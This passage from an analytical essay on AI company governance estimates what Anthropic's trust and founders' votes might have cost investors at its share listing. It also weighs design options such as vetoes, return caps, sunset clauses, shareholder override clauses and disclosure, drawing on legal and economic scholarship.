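Better evidence will take years. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single share class have trailed by 2.4 points, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. If Anthropic's shares did as well as the first group, buyers might have demanded a discount for its structure, or the business might have done better than they expected. One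 company's returns wouldn't be enough to tell which.

### What a 10% discount would have cost

Suppose the trust and the founders' votes did lower the price by 10%. Without them, the shares would have sold for $83 / 0.9 = $92.22. Anthropic itself sold about 1,417 million new shares, including those the suppliers bought, and received $117.6 billion before fees. At $92.22, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 1,275 million shares.

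Anthropic has about 18.1 billion shares after the sale, counting those it has promised but not yet issued. The earlier owners therefore kept 92.2% of the company when they could have kept 92.9%. The discount would have cost them the difference, worth about $11 billion at the offer price.

| Discount | Price without it | New shares needed | Cost to earlier owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $87.37 | 1,346 million | 0.4% of the company |
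| 10% | $92.22 | 1,275 million | 0.7% |
| 20% | $103.75 | 1,133 million | 1.5% |
| 30% | $118.57 | 992 million | 2.2% |

The cost is so small because Anthropic sold only about 8% of itself. The ordinary first-day jump cost earlier owners more. If Anthropic had sold its shares at $97, it could have raised the same amount by selling only 1,212 million, and earlier owners would have kept about 1% more of the company.

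This calculation assumes that investors dislike the structure but that it doesn't reduce the company's earnings. If the discount correctly predicts the profits that the company will give up for its mission, the earlier owners also lose 10% on the shares they kept, as in Jensen and Meckling's model. Most of the loss then comes from the mission itself, and selling shares to the public only reveals it. In either case, owners who sell soon, such as employees, lose 10% on what they sell. The founders sold about 23.6 million shares in the offering for nearly $2 billion, so a 10% discount would have cost them about $220 million.

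Existing owners would bear the cost again each time Anthropic sold more shares. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, with about $70 billion due within a year. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the sale roughly doubled that. The rest has to come from revenue, loans or new shares. If Anthropic sold another $300 billion of shares at $83 with the same hidden discount, its existing owners would give up a further 1.4% of the company.

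## What the evidence implies for the design of AI companies

Anthropic's shares sold above their planned price range although buyers got almost no say in the company, and OpenAI's valuation kept rising after its foundation secured the power to appoint the board. The designer of a new AI company might conclude that investors don't mind governance structures that protect a mission, but whether that is good news depends on why they don't mind.

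### Four readings of a missing discount

Investors who pay full price may think the protection is harmless because the controller will use it rarely and sensibly, or never. They may be too eager for the shares to care. Or they may value the mission, for example because customers and employees trust a company that has one, or because it lowers the chance of a ruinous accident.

All four beliefs produce the same share price today, but they would produce different prices later.

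| What investors believe | Price if the controller blocks something profitable | Price, relative to rivals, if capital becomes scarce | Price if the company drops the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is harmless | Falls by about the cost of that decision | Same | Same |
| The controller will never use it | Falls by much more | Same | Same |
| They don't care while demand is high | Hardly moves | Falls | Same |
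| The mission adds value | Falls by less than the decision costs, or rises | Same | Falls |

In the earlier example, the trust's directors withdraw a model for three months and Anthropic loses $8.5 billion, or about 0.6% of its value. If the shares fall by 0.6%, investors had already allowed for occasional delays. If the shares fall by 5%, investors have subtracted roughly another $66 billion for future interventions they hadn't expected before.

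The test is imperfect, because investors would also learn from the delay that the model was dangerous, and an ordinary board might have held it back too. Watching a second listed company with a similar controller would help, because its shares should also fall if investors have just learned that trustees really use their powers. OpenAI could be that company if it lists in 2027.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is the most drastic use so far of a mission-protecting control right at an AI company. The dismissal lasted five days, and buyers of OpenAI shares soon afterwards paid nearly the price agreed before it. That is consistent with investors believing that a controller can't sustain an expensive decision. If so, the protection avoids a market penalty only because investors expect it to do nothing, which is the explanation that should most worry a founder with a mission.

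### Too little or too much

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that controllers will do too little. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. Shareholders may prefer a responsible company, but each has too few votes to feel responsible for the result of a takeover bid, so they sell to whoever pays most. Directors who want to keep their jobs then run the company much as the bidder would.

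OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders to prevent this, but according to the chapter, they guarded against the wrong group. Employees and suppliers of computing power also own stock, and they can cripple an AI company by leaving. OpenAI shares worth $1 million at a valuation of $29 billion would have been worth about $2.8 million at the $80 billion valuation of early 2024, so the staff had a great deal to lose when the board dismissed Altman.

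In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that controllers may do too little but think they may also do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about two decades.

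In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against the wishes of its parent company, Unilever, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the rights to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors' decision harmed investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

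Fried and Reiter add that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The dispute probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because Unilever also made an unpopular bid for the drug company GSK's consumer business in early 2022. Fried also testified as an expert in a private arbitration that arose from one of the disputes in the paper, so he isn't a complete outsider.

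OpenAI is their other example. They point out that some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. So the same five days in 2023 are used as evidence that the board was too weak and that it was too reckless. Both can be true, because the board was able to start a crisis but lacked the power to resolve it, which is about the worst combination for both investors and the mission.

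### Who holds control

| Controller | What investors seem to charge | What could weaken the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Often a premium at first and a discount after about seven years | The founder changes their mind, retires or sells |
| Foundation with shares | No clear discount at large listed companies, and good loan terms | It needs dividends, and its board may overlap with the company's |
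| Trust without shares | Unknown, as only Anthropic has listed with one | It depends on the company for money and information |
| State | Studies disagree | Elections bring in new aims |

The good record that makes the foundation look like the best choice in this table comes from a different kind of company than an AI company. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish non-profits that control a business for its income from those that control it to change how it behaves. Novo Nordisk's foundation belongs mainly to the first group, because it needs the company's profits to pay for medical research. A foundation that exists to make AI safe may have to tell its company to earn less. Fried and Reiter therefore think neither Novo Nordisk nor the chocolate maker Hershey should reassure OpenAI's investors.

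There is still a case for foundation ownership of AI companies. Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations* summarizes an argument by Ørberg and Eldar that OpenAI increasingly resembles European foundation-owned companies and that this model can combine long-term control of the mission with more strategic flexibility than Anthropic's.

OpenAI's foundation now owns 26% of the company and plans to fund health research and other causes, so it gains from profits much as Novo Nordisk's foundation does. Eldar and Ørberg describe the 2025 restructuring as a shift towards the income model. Investors should object less to such a foundation, but its interest in profits also makes it less likely to stop a profitable product.

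Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with outside investors and a controller whose mission sharply conflicts with the investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect few others to adopt such a structure in a form that investors can't undo. Two of the three arrangements have broken down, which is a worrying record, but the count depends on how sharp the conflict must be for a company to qualify. At Triodos, a Dutch ethical bank, investors hold the economic rights while a foundation holds the votes and guards the bank's social purpose. Including companies like Triodos, where the conflict is milder, would make the record look better.

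How future controllers are chosen may matter as much as the legal form. The first independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its old board, and investors who bought Unilever shares in 2000 could not have predicted what those directors' successors would do. A rule that requires some trustees to have relevant expertise, or lets an outside body appoint some of them, would give investors and the public a better basis for predicting how future trustees will act.

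### A veto or a majority of the board

A veto over named decisions costs investors little if they can estimate how often its holder will refuse. For an AI company, the difficulty is choosing which decisions to name. A veto over selling the company does nothing about a dangerous model, while a veto over anything that affects safety could cover most of the business. Fried and Reiter note that safety questions probably arise in many AI projects, so the OpenAI foundation's power to block decisions on safety grounds may be very broad.

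Owners can also get around a veto. Ben & Jerry's directors could speak for the brand's mission, but Unilever still controlled operations and finance and used that control to bypass them.

A board majority is stronger, but investors will find it harder to price because its effect depends on the directors. Other rules can also weaken it. Before Anthropic listed, its charter allowed a separate agreement with investors to name matters that needed either 61% of the directors or the consent of one director chosen by investors. The trust could pick four of the seven directors, or 57%, which fell short of the 61% threshold. The agreement was private, so outsiders couldn't tell which decisions the trust's majority could make on its own.

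The most useful combination for safety is probably a board majority plus a short list of vetoes, each with a written test for when the controller may use it.

### Caps on returns

OpenAI's experience suggests that investors resist a cap on returns more than any other term. How much a cap costs them depends on its level. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that Microsoft would have needed $1.3 trillion in profits to reach a cap of 100 times its $13 billion investment. When OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. A cap of ten times would have begun to cost Microsoft money at that point, even though it was still far from a cap of 100 times.

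A cap on investors' returns protects safety only indirectly, by reducing what investors can gain from pushing for more profit. It does more to distribute wealth, but a company can do that without a cap by giving away some of its shares, as Anthropic did.

A limit on yearly payouts is milder. Better Society Capital, a British company that finances social enterprises, may pay its shareholders at most half of its cumulative profits after tax. Shareholders in a fast-growing AI company expect to gain from a higher share price instead of dividends, so such a limit wouldn't trouble them or restrain them much.

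### Sunset clauses

Sunset clauses can be worth a lot to investors. In the dividend formula, with a required return of 8% and growth of 3%, the dividends paid after year n make up this fraction of today's price:

(1.03 / 1.08)^n

If 72% of a company's value comes from dividends paid after year seven and 39% from dividends paid after year twenty, a governance structure that costs investors a tenth of every dividend lowers the company's value by 10% when the structure is permanent, 6.1% when it ends after twenty years and 2.8% when it ends after seven.

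But a fixed expiry date suits a founder's votes better than a safety mission. The benefits of founder control seem to fade as a company ages, whereas AI systems are likely to become more powerful, so a seven-year clause could end the protection when it matters most. By contrast, Fried and Reiter quote the lawyers who advised on Anthropic's trust as explaining that the majority of shareholders needed to change it grows over time, because the need for commitment increases as the technology advances.

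An event may be a better trigger than a date for ending special control rights. The departure of most founders is a sensible reason to end founders' votes, and Anthropic's charter has such a rule. A trust's powers could end when a government regulator starts to approve advanced models before release. Investors would then know that the company would not face both private and public restrictions forever. The charter would need to define precisely which powers the regulator must have, or shareholders and trustees would end up in court over whether a weak regulator counted.

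### Who can override the controller

An override clause lets shareholders or others remove a controller or cancel its powers. Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's version a "kill switch" and think it greatly lowers the risk of a breakdown, because trustees who know that a large majority of shareholders can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. They also doubt that shareholders would use it if humanity really were in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism.

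The weakness in this argument is that shareholders may not be able to tell a reckless trustee from one whose expensive decision is right. The share price falls in both cases, and the evidence of danger may be secret or disputed. Suppose trustees halt a product and a company worth $1.5 trillion loses 30% of its value. A fund that owns 1% has lost $4.5 billion of its clients' money, and if it votes to keep the trustees, it must explain why to those clients. Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes trustees more likely to do too little.

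Raising the vote threshold for removal protects the mission more but reassures investors less. Opponents need just over a third of the votes to block removal if the threshold is two-thirds, and just over 15% if it is 85%. It also matters whose votes count. The main concern in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is employees and suppliers with large shareholdings, and if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees already share the power to overrule the trust.

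Letting shareholders remove trustees, but only a year after voting to do so, could soften the trade-off. The trustees could still stop an imminent release, but investors would know that the loss had a limit. In the earlier example, three months without a major product cost $8.5 billion, so a full year would cost $34 billion, or about 2.3% of the company's value. The loss would be larger if customers left for good. No major AI company is known to have such a clause, so its effect on a company's value is untested.

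### Whether outsiders can check

Outsiders can't easily find out whether a controller is using its powers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by its trust now formed a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, tried to work out who they were. Kingston first counted Chris Liddell among them, then decided Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, was more likely. Fried and Reiter also list her as one of the trust's four directors at that time, which means a founder held one of the seats meant to check the founders.

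The public has little legal recourse if the trustees neglect their duties, because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that the company and large long-term shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. It notes that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who allow something profitable and unsafe.

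Denmark shows that supervision can matter even where foundations have a long history. Eldar and Ørberg report that, in a government survey, 64% of the country's enterprise foundations had made no grants in 1982. A 1984 law introduced stricter rules. Danish foundations now publish annual reports, and a regulator can step in when they hoard money.

Grants are easier to check than safety, however. Eldar and Ørberg suggest that independent bodies could certify companies that employ disadvantaged people, because these bodies can check whom a company hires. They see no equivalent for companies that pursue a general public good, and conclude that a non-profit controlling such a company needs strong government supervision. They also want the law to focus on keeping the non-profit independent of investors, whereas US rules focus on its donors. Two attorneys general can supervise OpenAI, though Fried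 and Reiter doubt they will have the means or political support to do so effectively.

Disclosure is probably the cheapest protection available. A company could publish the trust agreement, say which directors the trust chose, and report the trust's budget and staff. It could also report each delay the trust requested, leaving out technical details. Outsiders know from the chair's testimony in a lawsuit that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested delays. A regular record would help investors price the trust's behaviour and show whether they were right to call the protection harmless or had merely assumed that nobody would use it.

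### When to settle the terms

Founders can get these protections most cheaply when investors compete to fund them. Anthropic was in an unusually strong position before its listing. By Mowshowitz's count it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could have postponed the sale if buyers had rejected the founders' votes. OpenAI had less room to refuse investors' demands in 2025, when SoftBank could cut its investment by up to $20 billion if the restructuring was late.

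A company that pays for growth with repeated funding rounds has to defend its governance structure in each one. The law scholar Gad Weiss, whom Fried and Reiter cite, notes that venture capitalists can use staged funding to push a company to give safety a lower priority. Governance terms that a company wins when capital is plentiful may therefore not last when capital is scarce.

Raising money early is one way to protect a governance structure. On the earlier figures, a 10% discount at Anthropic's listing would have cost its existing owners about 0.7% of the company, which is probably a smaller loss than giving up the structure when cash is about to run out.

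The other defence is to require consent from an outsider who doesn't need the money. Carlsberg's foundation needed a regulator's approval to lower its own minimum stake, and still lowered it the year before a large acquisition, so the outsider must also have a clear duty to protect the mission. OpenAI's foundation has to notify California's attorney general before it agrees to weaken its own rights, which at least gives the state time to object.

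### Incentives and government

If employees with shares are the main threat to a mission, changing voting rights won't be enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses paying staff in shares, with more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents, usually measured over about three years. But some dangers may take decades to appear, and companies that tie executives' pay to social goals tend to set targets that the executives nearly always reach. The chapter suggests that a body like Anthropic's trust should measure the safety results.

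It also considers two unusual kinds of debt, which would let a company pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. One is a bond that the company wouldn't have to repay if it met its social goals. The other pays low interest and turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone who had pressed them to do so. Both need lenders who will give up money for the cause. Anthropic has about $70 billion of computing commitments due within a year, so a $1 billion bond of either kind would cover less than 1.5% of them.

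In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose explains why businesses controlled by non-profits do well in industries from brewing to AI. In their summary of the work, *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), they say that purpose can motivate employees in place of shares, and that performance pay may even weaken this motivation. If they are right, an AI company could give out fewer shares, leaving fewer employees with a reason to oppose its mission. But OpenAI started as a non-profit with a strong purpose and later gave its employees equity anyway. Rivals' offers to skilled researchers make it hard for any one company to stop offering equity.

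In a 2023 article quoted by Board Agenda, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita writes that private arrangements "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition.

Fried and Reiter give a further reason to involve governments. If only one or two companies have controllers who will give up profit, their rivals will rush to take the opportunities they pass up. When one of these companies halts a product, the public then gains little, while its shareholders bear the full cost. Safety rules that applied to every developer would stop customers from moving to an unrestricted rival, so the public would gain more, and a trust that insisted on the same precautions would cost its investors much less.
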